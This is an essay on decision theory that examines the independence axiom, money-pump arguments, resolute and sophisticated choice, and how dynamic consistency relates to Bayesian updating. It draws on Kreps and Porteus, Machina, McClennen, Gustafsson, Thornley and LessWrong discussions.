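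Independence holds again once the outcome includes the preparation. Another LessWrong user, benelliott, replied to kilobug that "a trip to Ecuador" is not an outcome, because it doesn't settle whether the traveller is prepared. In the numerical case, the outcomes are Ecuador with the right gear, Ecuador with the wrong gear, the same two for Iceland, and the laptop, which is worth the same whatever gear comes with it. If the traveller buys Iceland gear, both mixtures give a half chance of Iceland with the right gear. The other half chance is of a laptop, worth 9, in one mixture and of Ecuador with the wrong gear, worth 6, in the other. Independence implies that the mixture with the laptop is better, and the traveller agrees. The traveller's preference for Ecuador with the right gear over a laptop doesn't affect the comparison, because a traveller who bought Iceland gear has no chance of getting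 that outcome.

Kilobug objected that this replaces the few options a person faces with a huge number of imaginary ones, since there are many degrees of preparation and the recipient might also buy a laptop in the meantime. The objection is fair about the work involved, but it doesn't give a case in which the axiom fails. Benelliott compared the axiom to a theorem about right angles, which holds even though no desk has a perfectly square corner. The approximation is in treating two outcomes as the same. As a rule of thumb, Benelliott considers this usually harmless once the draw is over, but says that someone facing a long wait should count the decisions they will make during it.

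By that rule, the delay matters little to the example chooser, because the coin lands a minute after they set the switch and they wouldn't make a decision as large as buying a house in that minute. If the draw were a year away, a sure million would have a real advantage, because its owner could quit their job today.

### Wanting to know sooner or later

People may also care when they find out, even if they can't act on the news. Ergin and Sarver change their example so that the person hoping for a promotion has no savings and cannot borrow. Hearing the decision early no longer lets them spend more, but they may still want to know early. *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978) develops a theory of such preferences and shows that no single utility function over payoffs can represent them.

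In a simple example of the theory, the promotion has a utility of 1, no promotion has a utility of 0, and the two are equally likely. When the first news could arrive, the person calculates their expected utility given what they know and squares it. If they hear the decision then, they have an even chance of 1² or 0², which averages 0.5. If they hear later, their expected utility is still 0.5 at that point, and its square is 0.25, so they prefer to hear early. Someone who took square roots instead would get 0.5 for hearing early and about 0.71 for hearing late, so they would prefer to wait. Both people satisfy independence when they compare lotteries that all resolve on the same date, but they violate reduction because they value lotteries with the same final probabilities differently depending on when they resolve.

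Chew and Epstein (1989), in *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes Towards the Timing of the Resolution of Uncertainty*, distinguish two situations that the phrase "two-stage lottery" can describe. In much of the theory, the stages only organize the probabilities and no real time passes between them, so it would be odd to care about timing. Caring about timing is quite natural if the second draw happens months after the first.

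It is hard to tell from someone's choices whether they want early news for its own sake or because they can use it. Kreps and Porteus (1979), in *Temporal von Neumann-Morgenstern and Induced Preferences*, offered a way to interpret the preferences in their earlier theory as induced by an unseen decision. Ergin and Sarver extend this to a much wider class of preferences for early news. In each case, the person behaves as if they take some hidden action after the early news and before the rest of the news arrives. The action might be choosing furniture that suits a higher income, or just getting used to the idea of a lower one.

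By the inequality above, a need to prepare can make early news valuable but never harmful. So if someone puts off opening a medical result until after a holiday, preparation cannot be the whole explanation. They probably want to keep hoping for a while, or to avoid dread. To study preferences about timing separately from planning, Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) used lotteries over tedious work and time watching YouTube, which people couldn't save or rearrange after learning the result.

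One of Ergin and Sarver's hidden actions, the effort of comparing options, affects the choice between planning ahead and deciding later. A student has to rank two schools before knowing whether both will have a place for her. Her ranking is a policy, since it settles which school she attends if she can get into either. In standard models she gains nothing by finding out first. But comparing schools properly takes effort, which she wastes if only one turns out to be open to her, so she would rather learn what is available before comparing them. Running the same admissions process a month earlier would not help her, although it would help a student who wanted to look for a house near her school. The theorem ignores the effort of making a plan, which can be large for a policy with many branches.

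Robin Pope has criticized Kreps and Porteus for solving only part of the problem. Pope and Selten report her argument that Kreps and Porteus's substitution axioms prevent the theory from treating the chooser's knowledge consistently. In the travel case, swapping a sure thing for an equally good gamble also changes what the person knows while waiting, and therefore what they can plan.

### How finely to describe an outcome

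If outcomes can include gear and timing, they can also include feelings. Kilobug suggested that losing with 1B hurts more than losing with 2B. Someone who picks 1B and gets nothing knows they gave up a sure million, while someone who gets nothing from 2B can tell themselves they would probably have lost anyway.

Suppose getting nothing ordinarily has utility 0, $1 million has utility 0.85, and $5 million has utility 1. Let r be the utility of getting nothing after giving up a sure million. The chooser prefers 2B to 2A because its expected utility is 0.45, compared with 0.425 for 2A. They prefer 1A to 1B if 0.85 is greater than 0.9 + 0.1r, which requires r to be below -0.5. So the regret has to lower utility by more than half of what winning $5 million adds. That is a lot of regret, but a chooser who feels it maximizes expected utility and satisfies all the axioms.

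The regret explanation depends on what the chooser sees. If r is -0.6, 1B is worth 0.84. When 2B is a single draw from a closed box, the chooser never learns whether 2A would have paid. But if they watch the coin land tails and then watch 1B lose, they know that 1A would have given them a million, and they feel the same regret as before. Before the toss, the plan "1B if tails" is therefore worth half of 0.84, or 0.42, while "1A if tails" is worth 0.425. A chooser moved by regret would plan on 1A and still want it after seeing tails. Regret can explain the preference for 2B when the draw is hidden, but not why someone would plan on 1B and switch after watching the coin.

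An outcome can also include the procedure that led to it. Suppose the grandmother doesn't mind which grandchild she takes around the world, but would rather toss a coin than pick one, because a toss is fairer. Her preference violates independence, which implies that a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either of them. The violation disappears if "the older child goes after a fair toss" and "the older child goes because Grandma picked her" count as different outcomes.

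But the theorem also requires her to rank every lottery over the new outcomes, including one that gives "the older child goes after a fair toss" with certainty. That lottery is impossible, because a fair toss also gives the younger child a chance. The theorem requires preferences over impossible lotteries like this when an outcome's description includes the chances that led to it. Kilobug's critics could describe every outcome in the travel case without this problem, because a person can be certain to end up in Ecuador with the wrong gear.

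A more familiar objection is that rewriting outcomes can rescue independence from any evidence. A guide that kilobug had read illustrates the axiom with an apple and an orange, each mixed with the same chance of cholera. If outcomes are whole histories, kilobug pointed out, the prize becomes an apple eaten by someone who remembers nearly getting cholera. Every change to a lottery then changes all of its outcomes, so the two sides of the axiom never contain the same A and nobody can violate it.

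Diecidue and colleagues give a mathematical version of this complaint for the utility of gambling. Suppose a person prefers a sure outcome to a gamble whenever the sure outcome's value is at least the gamble's value minus some penalty for gambling, and the penalty can differ for every pair of options. Then, for each pair, we can choose a penalty that produces the observed preference. The formula therefore fits everyone, including people with circular preferences. The psychologist Amos Tversky had complained in 1967 that the approach yields no testable predictions.

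The best-known reply comes from the philosopher John Broome, who proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In a LessWrong commenter's example, $100 earned, $100 received as a gift and $100 stolen are three different outcomes under this rule, because it is reasonable to care how one got the money. Whether a winning ticket was blue or green normally gives nobody a reason to prefer one outcome to the other. A person who ranks lotteries differently because of the color therefore violates independence, and can't avoid the violation by listing the colors as separate outcomes.

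Broome's rule gives the axiom content again, but it requires judging which differences are worth caring about before applying the axiom. Independence was supposed to be a test of consistency that anyone could apply without judging what people want. People who disagree about which differences matter will also disagree about who has failed the test. If losing a sure million would make the example chooser miserable for years, most people would let them count the misery as part of the outcome. It is much less clear whether they may count the loss of certainty if they would feel nothing in particular and simply think that certainty deserves extra weight.

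The same judgment arises after an observation. Suppose the coin has landed tails and the chooser wins $1 million. We have to decide whether that is a different outcome from winning $1 million when heads would have paid just as well. If the difference can justify a preference, the chooser may go on caring about heads after seeing tails and still satisfy all four axioms. To deny that it can is already to accept something close to separability, the principle in dispute. So an argument for separability that relies on how we list the outcomes assumes its own conclusion.

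### When the world responds to the chooser

In all the examples so far, the prizes and probabilities would have been the same for anyone. The HET Website explains that von Neumann and Morgenstern treat probabilities as given by "Nature", so the chooser can't influence them. The theorem also assumes that a person's way of choosing affects what they receive only through the choices themselves.

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, objects that people often gain or lose because of how their minds work. Friends may trust someone only if that person holds certain ethical principles. A ruler who picks unpopular policies may lose office and the power to pick any policy, and a dieter who is too strict may lose control and overeat. A company that hires brilliant young scientists for their creativity often has to spend a good deal more to keep them from disrupting its other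 work. In each case, a person who compares only the listed prizes leaves out an effect of their own character or method of choosing.

In *Three key problems with Von-Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theory*, MacIver notes that the closer two options are in value, the longer it takes to tell which is better and the less it matters. A sensible person therefore stops calculating and picks more or less at random, and might choose the slightly better option 60% of the time. MacIver adds that people often discover their preferences by choosing. Someone who has never eaten durian, a strong-smelling fruit, may accept the first one and refuse the second because they learned from the first that they don't like it. One can describe these as two different choices made with different information, but the theorem assumes a chooser who already knows how good everything is.

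A common answer to Salamon is that none of this contradicts the axioms, because a person can have a very complicated utility function that includes their friendships, their self-control and the time they spend thinking. That is correct, and the same repair worked for the travel gear. It also has the same problem, because a utility function over everything, including how one's own mind works, can fit any behaviour.

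The repair also changes what the theorem supports. Suppose a billionaire can tell what people really prefer and gives $10 million to anyone who has the example chooser's preferences. Someone who maximizes expected utility, values money and can change their own preferences would gain $10 million by adopting them, but would then sometimes choose badly between smaller gambles. Given any ordinary utilities, they should make the change. This decision satisfies independence and leads them to adopt preferences that violate it.

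The billionaire example is far-fetched, but Salamon's examples of friends and voters are realistic. Later thought experiments use predictors that respond more precisely to a person's policy. The theorem remains true in all these cases, but to conclude that someone does best by obeying the axioms in each separate choice, we must also assume that nobody rewards them for choosing differently.

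## Arguments from choices made in stages

Most defenders of independence since Samuelson have argued from a tree like the one for the coin problem. In that tree, heads pays nothing and tails leads to a choice between a sure $1 million (1A) and a 90% chance of $5 million (1B). The example chooser prefers 1A to 1B when those are the only options, but prefers 2B to 2A. The defenders argue that anyone who faces this tree with both preferences must violate a principle that is harder to give up than independence, and may also lose money.

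### Deriving independence from three principles

The derivation uses the principles of separability, reduction and dynamic consistency. Dynamic consistency means carrying out the plan that was best at the start at each later point.

1. In a fresh choice, with no coin, the chooser prefers 1A to 1B.
2. After tails, 1A and 1B are the only lotteries they can still get. By separability, they choose as they would in the fresh choice, and take 1A.
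3. By dynamic consistency, they would have taken 1B if "1B if tails" had been the better plan before the toss. So it was not the better plan.
4. By reduction, "1A if tails" is worth the same as 2A, and "1B if tails" is worth the same as 2B.
5. So the chooser does not prefer 2B to 2A.

The example chooser prefers 2B, so they must break at least one of the three principles. The same argument works for any lotteries A and B in place of 1A and 1B, any lottery C in place of winning nothing, and any probability p in place of a half. Someone who follows all three principles and prefers A to B therefore cannot prefer pB + (1-p)C to pA + (1-p)C.

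Independence is slightly stronger than this, because it also rules out a tie between the mixtures. If someone prefers A to B but finds the two mixtures equally good, we can take a sum off every prize in A that is small enough that they still prefer it to B. The mixture with the reduced A is now worse than the mixture with B, which is the reversal that the five steps rule out. This extra argument needs a few more assumptions, such as transitivity. Gustafsson shows in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* that how much one must assume to defend independence depends a good deal on the version.

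The best-known argument of this kind comes from the economist Peter Hammond, whose *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988) starts from behaviour in decision trees instead of preferences between lotteries. Hammond assumed separability, meaning that people behave in part of a tree as they would if that part were the whole tree. He also assumed that the consequences they choose depend only on which consequences are available, whatever the shape of the tree. This second assumption replaces both dynamic consistency and reduction. Hammond called his whole approach consequentialism, whereas some papers use the word for separability alone. From these assumptions he derived independence and a complete and transitive ordering, and he added continuity to get expected utility.

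Later authors separated these principles. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *Atemporal dynamic consistency and expected utility theory*, worked with preferences between compound lotteries, whose stages need not take any time. Volij (1994) named all three principles in the title *Dynamic Consistency, Consequentialism and The Reduction of Compound Lotteries*. In *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty*, a chapter written with Horst Zank, Hammond himself later adopted a similar division, which the economist Robin Cubitt had proposed in 1996.

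The converse also holds. Etchart-Vincent (2002) states the theorem in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*. If someone has complete, transitive and continuous preferences and accepts separability and reduction, they are dynamically consistent exactly when they satisfy independence. So someone who maximizes expected utility can choose afresh at every point and will still carry out their best plan, as the walker with the barometer did.

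In 2022, Hammond published a result that he regards as an advance on his 1988 paper. It concerns preferences he calls prerational, because planning by them avoids predictably regrettable consequences. He shows that preferences are prerational exactly when they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a strict form of Savage's sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence for events without known probabilities.

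A plan can't be observed directly, so it is hard to tell whether someone has broken it. To get around this, Etchart-Vincent compares two versions of the problem. In one, the chooser sets the switch before the toss and cannot change it afterwards. In the other, they choose after seeing tails. They are dynamically consistent if they pick the same lottery in both versions.

### Giving up one of the principles

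The example chooser can keep both preferences by rejecting reduction. They then prefer 2B to 2A when a single draw decides the outcome, but prefer "1A if tails" to "1B if tails" when a coin toss comes first. They are dynamically consistent because they plan on 1A and take it, and their choice after tails ignores what heads would have brought. Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, developed a theory of this kind because people seem to violate reduction while still preferring a compound lottery when one of its parts improves. The chooser must accept that the value of a 45% chance of $5 million can depend on how many draws produce it. Etchart-Vincent adds that large trees become much harder to evaluate.

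If the chooser keeps reduction and separability, they have to give up dynamic consistency. Their best plan is 1B, but after tails they take 1A. Defenders of independence usually have this case in mind, because it is the one where a trader can make money from the chooser.

Dynamic consistency is open to dispute even for people who maximize expected utility. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* describes a betting problem with a predictor who foresees what people will do. On one version of causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would bring about, the best plan differs from the best acts taken one at a time. The chooser does better without control over the whole plan, because the predictor offers worse options to people who have it. Such cases arise only when a person's circumstances depend on how they choose. The coin in the example does not depend on this, so these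 cases do not justify that chooser's inconsistency.

The remaining possibility is to reject separability. After tails, a chooser who does this takes 1B because it belongs to the plan they ranked highest, although they would take 1A if there had been no coin toss. They keep reduction and dynamic consistency but violate independence. The rest of the dispute is mainly about whether this is reasonable or just stubborn.

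### Yudkowsky's two pennies

Yudkowsky shows how the conflict can make the chooser lose money. The switch starts at A a minute before the toss, so the chooser holds 2A. They prefer 2B, so they pay a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands heads, they get nothing and have lost the penny. If it lands tails, they hold 1B, prefer 1A, and pay another penny to move the switch back. They would have had the same lottery if they had left the switch alone, and would have saved one penny after heads or two after tails.

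The observation matters in the step after the toss. Yudkowsky's chooser, "having observed the coin and updated on its state", sees a 90% chance of $5 million and is assumed to prefer a sure million. But that preference comes from the original choice between 1A and 1B, which involved no coin. Applying it after tails assumes separability, the step Garrabrant disputes.

The example also has a simpler weakness, unrelated to observation, which is that Yudkowsky does not say that the chooser knows about the second offer when accepting the first. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, requires that the chooser know the whole set-up in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more than you need not be a sign of irrationality. A chooser who knew about both offers could reason that they would move the switch back after tails, and so keep their first penny.

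### Three kinds of chooser

How someone uses this knowledge depends on how they plan. Naive choosers pick the plan they like best without asking whether they will stick to it. Sophisticated choosers work backwards from the last choice, discard the plans they would abandon, and pick the best of the rest. Resolute choosers pick the plan they like best and carry it out.

Etchart-Vincent illustrates the difference with Hammond's 1976 example of a person who can do without alcohol but could not stop drinking once they started. They would most like to drink for a while and stop before it harms them. A naive person starts drinking with this intention and becomes addicted, while a sophisticated person foresees the addiction and never starts. Only a resolute person, or someone with another person's help, could drink for a while and then stop. The drinker's desires change along the way, as Ulysses's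 do, whereas in the coin problem the three kinds of chooser differ only in what they do with a piece of news.

In Yudkowsky's version, naive choosers pay the first penny because they plan to keep 1B, then pay the second after tails because they no longer want it. Sophisticated choosers foresee this and leave the switch at A. Resolute choosers pay the first penny and refuse the second offer. They end up with 2B for a penny, which they prefer to the 2A they started with, so the penny is not wasted.

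Gustafsson describes another pump, which works on sophisticated choosers because they look ahead. In the coin example, the switch now starts at B. Before the toss, the trader offers to lock it there for a penny. If the chooser leaves it unlocked and the coin lands tails, the trader will offer to move it to A for free. The sophisticated chooser knows they would accept the free move, so leaving the switch unlocked amounts to holding 2A. They prefer 2B less a penny to 2A, so they pay for the lock. But they could have had 2B for nothing by turning down both offers, which would have left them a penny better off however the coin and the lottery came out.

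| Chooser | Switch starts at A, and each move costs a penny | Switch starts at B, a lock costs a penny, and the move after tails is free |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2A, less one penny after heads or two after tails | 2A |
| Sophisticated | 2A | 2B, less a penny |
| Resolute | 2B, less a penny | 2B |

Naive choosers lose no money in the second problem because they refuse the lock, believing they will keep 1B. But they still end up with 2A, which they liked less than either alternative at the start.

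The online essay *On The Independence Axiom* originally presented sophisticated choice as a second way to violate independence and stay safe from money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in a comment that, on the usual definition, a money pump leaves someone paying for what they could have kept for free, even though they knew the offers in advance. They don't have to trade back and forth, so the sophisticated chooser who buys the lock meets the definition. The essay now includes a note conceding that sophisticated choosers are exploitable in a way that resolute choosers are not.

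Someone might defend buying the lock, since the chooser could not count on their later self to refuse the free move. Gustafsson accepts that the first choice in such a pump can be rational, given the chooser's preferences. He objects to the preferences themselves, because they prevent the chooser from getting 2B for free.

Another of his pumps works on Allais's original figures. In the first of Allais's choices, people tend to take a sure $1 million over a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, they tend to take a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. Give someone with both preferences a ticket that depends on a fair coin:

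- Heads: the 11% chance of $1 million.
- Tails: the lottery with a 1% chance of nothing.

Whichever way the coin lands, the chooser holds the lottery they like less and will pay to exchange it for the other one in its pair. With or without these exchanges, the ticket gives a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, so the chooser gains nothing by paying. If they foresee this, they will pay a smaller sum at the start to be rid of the later offers, but they could have avoided that payment too by refusing every offer.

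I find this pump more troubling for the Allais preferences than the two-pennies argument, because the loss doesn't depend on how the person would choose between 1A and 1B if there were no other risks.

The argument still relies on separability, since it treats each exchange after the toss as a new choice. A resolute chooser refuses both exchanges and loses nothing.

A resolute chooser ranks whole plans and carries out the best one. If they like money and know all the offers in advance, no set of offers can leave them with what they started with and less money. They could always refuse every offer and keep what they have, which is a better plan. This argument does not use the independence axiom.

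### Machina on risks already run

The classic defence of choosers who reject separability is the economist Mark Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), which argues that imposing separability on people who violate independence begs the question against them. Independence forbids the choice between A and B from depending on C while C is still possible, and separability forbids the same dependence once C has failed to occur. Someone who violates independence because they care about the whole spread of possibilities has the same reason to reject both. If we make them choose as if C had never been possible, and they then abandon their plan, we have caused the inconsistency.

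Machina compared a risk that someone has run to a good that they have consumed. How much dinner a person wants depends on what they ate for lunch. Similarly, a chooser who has seen tails has already borne a 50% risk of getting nothing, and their preference between 1A and 1B may depend on having borne it. If their preference depends on that risk in the way their original ranking of plans implies, they will want 1B after tails and have no reason to move the switch.

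His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children. Like the grandmother with the trip around the world, she would rather toss a coin than choose between them. After she tosses, the losing child points out that she prefers a toss to giving the winner the treat, so she ought to toss again. If she considered only what could still happen, she would have to agree, both now and after every later toss. She answers that the child has already had a chance, and most people would agree with her.

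Defenders of expected utility can also agree with her if they count the fair toss as part of the outcome, but the chooser in the example can then ask to count the risk of heads as well. The defenders might answer that the losing child had a chance and may care about that, while no one but the chooser had a stake in the million.

It is a little too strong to say that the derivation begs the question for everyone. Before the toss, heads is still possible and it is not strange to let it affect the value of a plan, but after tails, nobody will receive the money that heads would have paid. Someone unsure about independence could find separability obvious for this reason and learn something from the derivation. But the derivation gives no reason to accept independence to someone who has considered separability and rejects it.

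Machina's view is also harder to apply because it needs a starting point. If the coin toss still matters, so might the risk of a crash on the way to the casino, or last year's lottery ticket. A person who chooses based only on what can still happen can ignore all of these. Someone who rejects separability must either keep track of past risks or have a reason to start the decision tree at a particular point.

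### McClennen's resolute choice and Gustafsson's dilemma

Edward McClennen, a philosopher, defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute chooser evaluates the whole tree, adopts the best plan and carries it out, even where a step would look wrong to someone who came to it fresh. If the objection to violating independence is that people who do so lose money, or end up with less than they could have had by their own standards, then resolute choosers answer it, because they get 2B for nothing and the other two kinds of chooser do not. *On The Independence Axiom* compares resolute choice to keeping a commitment that was worth making but has since become burdensome.

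Machina's chooser and McClennen's can make exactly the same choices, but for different reasons. After tails, Machina's chooser prefers 1B because of the risk they have borne. McClennen's chooser might be tempted by 1A but take 1B because that was the plan. Gustafsson's main objection to resolute choice is a dilemma about this temptation. If the chooser still prefers 1A after tails, taking 1B means acting against their own preference. If they now prefer 1B, their preferences have changed, and that change doesn't defend the preferences they started with.

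On the first side of the dilemma, Gustafsson argues that a preference should already reflect everything the person cares about, including the value of keeping to plans, so nothing is left to justify choosing what they prefer less. The resolute chooser may answer that following the plan gives them more than they would have had without one. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but that after tails the alternative to following it is 1A, which they prefer, rather than going without a plan.

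On the second side, he writes that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments", since having to replace one's preferences to avoid losing money counts against the original preferences. He adds that an ability to change one's preferences at will would be an extra option at the start of the tree. A trader could charge for that option, and a high enough price would put the chooser back in the original problem. He makes the same point about choosers who claim that adopting a plan leaves them unable to deviate from it, though they can plainly still move the switch.

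The reply in the comments on *On The Independence Axiom* is that the preference was always about whole plans. Before the toss, the chooser ranks "1B if tails" above "1A if tails". After tails, they still rank the plans this way, so they take 1B to carry out the plan they prefer. Their preference for 1A over 1B applied to a problem with no coin, where they would still choose 1A. So they neither act against a preference nor change one. The dilemma arises only if we assume that a person's real preferences at any point in the tree are the ones they would have if the tree had started there.

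Gustafsson also considers people like this, whom he describes as caring about how they arrived at an outcome. He accepts that they could avoid the pumps, but denies that their preferences are rational. He argues that any reasons someone had for adopting the plan are no longer relevant after tails, so caring about the plan then is like caring about a sunk cost. He acknowledges that this substantially restricts what people may rationally want, and that it departs from a purely formal decision theory, which would allow any consistent preferences.

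That acknowledgment matters more than the dilemma itself. Money-pump arguments attracted people because they seemed to need only a dislike of losing money for nothing. They can't rely on that dislike against a chooser who ranks whole plans, because this chooser doesn't lose any money. They must rely instead on the claim that a chance which did not come up is no reason for anything, which is separability again. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a critique of Gustafsson's book, objects that the book's entire chain of reasoning relies on separability, including the parts directed against foresight and resoluteness. This seems broadly right, although the comparison with sunk costs does give separability some independent support. Many people who would keep to 1B in theory would feel foolish turning down a sure million because of how a coin might have landed.

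Another commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* thinks that rejecting separability is no better than being pumped, since either way people satisfy their preferences less well than they could. This assumes that the relevant preference is the one for 1A in isolation. Taking 1B gives up nothing by the chooser's ranking of plans. Also, someone who pays for the lock has a penny less however things turn out, whereas someone who takes 1B after tails has a 90% chance of ending up $4 million richer than if they had taken 1A.

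The same commenter makes a better objection to the essay's example of an investor who maximizes the long-run growth rate of their wealth. The essay calls this investor resolute because they form a strategy and stick to it, but anyone who maximizes expected utility does that too. To show that someone rejects separability, one needs a case where they keep to the plan even though they would choose differently if they decided afresh. The coin problem provides such a case after the coin lands tails.

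*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) examines whether a person's attitude to a risky prospect is one of their ends or only a way of pursuing good outcomes. If it is one of their ends, then what they want differs before and after the toss, and this conflict does not show that they failed by their own standards at either time. If it is only a way of pursuing outcomes, they can follow their ranking of the original plans throughout without acting against any of their ends. The paper concludes that the argument from choices in stages fails in both cases, and that rational pursuit of one's ends allows more than expected utility theory does.

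### The dispute over coherence theorems

Yudkowsky presents the two pennies as an illustration of a larger body of results, which he and other writers on AI call coherence theorems. He holds that anyone whose choices don't fit expected utility maximization must be following a dominated strategy, one that leaves them worse off in some way and better off in none. Writers on AI safety have used this claim to predict that sufficiently capable AI systems will behave like expected utility maximizers.

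Thornley argues that no theorem shows that agents who fail to maximize expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem relate axioms to a utility function and do not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems concern sure losses, but they constrain a person's probabilities, not their preferences between outcomes. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky names as the real argument behind his example, is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

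Money-pump arguments do try to connect the axioms to losses. Thornley's point about them is that they reach their conclusions only through substantive assumptions, which someone can deny without contradiction, so the conclusions are not theorems. Gustafsson would not disagree, since he lists his assumptions after each argument. For the pump with the lock, they come to the following:

- The chooser reasons backwards from later choices to earlier ones.
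- If they prefer one thing to another, they would pay some small price to get it.
- It is irrational to pay for something one could have kept by refusing every offer, if one knew the offers in advance.
- A trader could really set up these offers.
- Preferences that force someone to be irrational in one possible situation are irrational in every situation.
- Separability holds.

Reduction is not on the list because it follows from Gustafsson's definition of a prospect as a set of probabilities for final outcomes. The assumptions are otherwise fairly weak. Someone who buys the lock has no choices left to make, so the argument does not require people to trust their own judgment after a mistake. The fifth assumption is open to doubt because it rules out preferences on the basis of what would happen with a trader the person may never meet. But most people who reject the argument reject the last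 assumption.

Thornley's own objection concerns completeness. He defends people with gaps in their preferences by appealing to the rule that protected the person with the two job offers, which is never to choose anything worse than an option they have already turned down. He points out that this rule never makes them act against a preference. He adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they fail without it. That is true of the argument for the full independence axiom, but the argument for the weaker version, which forbids only outright reversals, does not need completeness. Thornley's rule therefore does not help the example chooser.

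The best defence against these money pumps is resolute choice, and it is enough to refute the general claim about dominated strategies. A resolute chooser may prefer 1A to 1B in a fresh choice, prefer 2B to 2A, and take 1B after tails. No utility function fits all three, but the chooser never pays for anything they could have kept for free. Updateless choosers, who judge each policy by the probabilities they held before observing anything, are safe from these pumps for the same reason.

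## Theorems about updating and the value of information

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage extended expected utility theory to people who have to judge the probabilities themselves. He began with preferences between acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every state and a state settles every fact the chooser is unsure about. He derived a utility for each outcome and a probability for each state from axioms about these preferences.

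Savage also defined what it means to prefer one act to another given an event. With that definition, we can ask how someone's preferences after an observation should relate to the ones they had before it.

### The sure-thing principle

Savage introduced his counterpart of the independence axiom with a story about a businessman considering buying a property. He believes the next presidential election will affect how good a purchase it is. He asks himself whether he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and decides he would. He decides the same for the Democrat. Since he would buy in either case, he buys without knowing who will win.

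The formal axiom is more general. Suppose two acts have the same outcomes as each other if an event E does not occur. Under the sure-thing principle, replacing those shared outcomes with any others, making the same change to both acts, must not change which act the chooser prefers.

Allais's original choices show what the principle forbids. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* describes them as a draw from 100 tickets. The first option pays $5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and nothing on ticket 1, and the second pays $1 million on tickets 1 to 11. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options. If those tickets pay nothing, most people choose the first option. If they pay $1 million, most people choose the second, which then guarantees $1 million. Their preference therefore depends on a payment that is the same under both options.

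Someone who accepts the principle can define a preference given E. They prefer f to g given E if they prefer "f if E occurs, otherwise h" to "g if E occurs, otherwise h". The principle guarantees that the preference is the same for every act h. A person with Allais's preferences has no such preference given a ticket from 1 to 11, because their choice changes with h.

The axiom concerns the businessman's present preferences between acts that differ only if the Republican wins. It does not involve knowledge, although he imagines knowing who has won. His preference given a Republican victory is therefore not a prediction of what he will want the morning after the election, and the axiom does not require the two to agree.

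### Where Bayes' rule comes from

For someone who maximizes expected utility, a short calculation shows what a preference given E amounts to. Write P(s) for the probability of state s. The expected utility of "f if E occurs, otherwise h" is

(sum over states in E of P(s) × u(f(s))) + (sum over states outside E of P(s) × u(h(s)))

The expected utility of "g if E occurs, otherwise h" has the same second sum, so that sum cancels when we compare the two. The chooser therefore prefers f to g given E exactly when f has the larger first sum. Dividing both first sums by P(E) doesn't change which is larger, but it turns each weight P(s) into P(s)/P(E), the probability of s given E. So the chooser prefers f to g given E exactly when f has the higher expected utility under the probabilities given by Bayes' rule.

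In the barometer example, let E be the event that the needle falls. This has probability 0.6, and the probability that the needle falls and the walk is dry is 0.12. Taking the umbrella after a fall contributes 0.6 × 5 = 3 to the value of a policy, and leaving it contributes 0.12 × 10 = 1.2. Whatever the walker plans to do after a steady reading adds the same amount in both cases. Dividing the two contributions by 0.6 gives 5 and 2, the expected utilities the walker would calculate after seeing the needle fall.

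This cancellation is what it formally means to stop caring about the branch that did not occur. The terms cancel because expected utility is a sum to which each state contributes separately. The calculation uses only the walker's original probabilities, so they cancel even before the needle has moved. If a chooser doesn't rank acts by such a sum, the outcomes outside E may not cancel.

### Consistency and conditioning

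The walker's actual preferences after the reading are a separate matter, and economists have proved several theorems that link them to Bayes' rule. *Conservative Updating* (Kovach, 2021) states the main result, that dynamic consistency and separability together are equivalent to Bayesian updating for someone who maximizes expected utility after every observation.

The link between dynamic consistency, expected utility and Bayesian updating was familiar long before anyone proved it in full. In *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, Epstein and Le Breton (1993) kept Savage's axioms except for the sure-thing principle, added dynamic consistency, and found that beliefs must then be updated by Bayes' rule. In *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, Ghirardato (2002) formally proved the link for agents whose probabilities are entirely subjective.

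*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) includes a version of this result for noisy signals such as the barometer. The proof compares two plans that differ only in the act chosen after one signal. By the cancellation above, the person initially ranks the plans using their original probabilities conditional on that signal. Dynamic consistency requires them to keep this ranking after seeing the signal. Only one set of probabilities can produce that ranking for every pair of acts, so the later probabilities must be the conditional ones.

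The theorem doesn't guarantee that the person interprets the signal correctly. Suppose a walker raises their estimate of the chance of rain from 60% to 90% after the barometer's needle falls, though the true frequencies support only 80%. The walker is still dynamically consistent if they believe that the needle falls before 90% of rainy walks and 15% of dry ones. A walker who reacts too little can also be consistent. If they think the barometer is equally likely to work or to move at random, they would expect a fall before 65% of rainy walks and 40% of dry ones, and a fall would raise their estimate only to about 71%. Noor and Yang prove that a person of this kind follows Bayes' rule with doubts about the source, and that such doubts can make rare messages less convincing. For example, an email in which a colleague asks for money is so unusual that it suggests a scam.

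Some other ways of updating do violate dynamic consistency. Kovach studies people who move only part of the way from their old probabilities to the Bayesian ones. After a steady reading, Bayes' rule would lower the chance of rain from 60% to 30%, but a walker who moves a fifth of the way lowers it only to 54%. Leaving the umbrella is then worth 4.6 and carrying it is worth 5, so they carry it, even though before the reading they preferred to leave it behind in that case. They now carry it whatever the reading. By their original probabilities, this is worth 5, while their best plan was worth 5.8.

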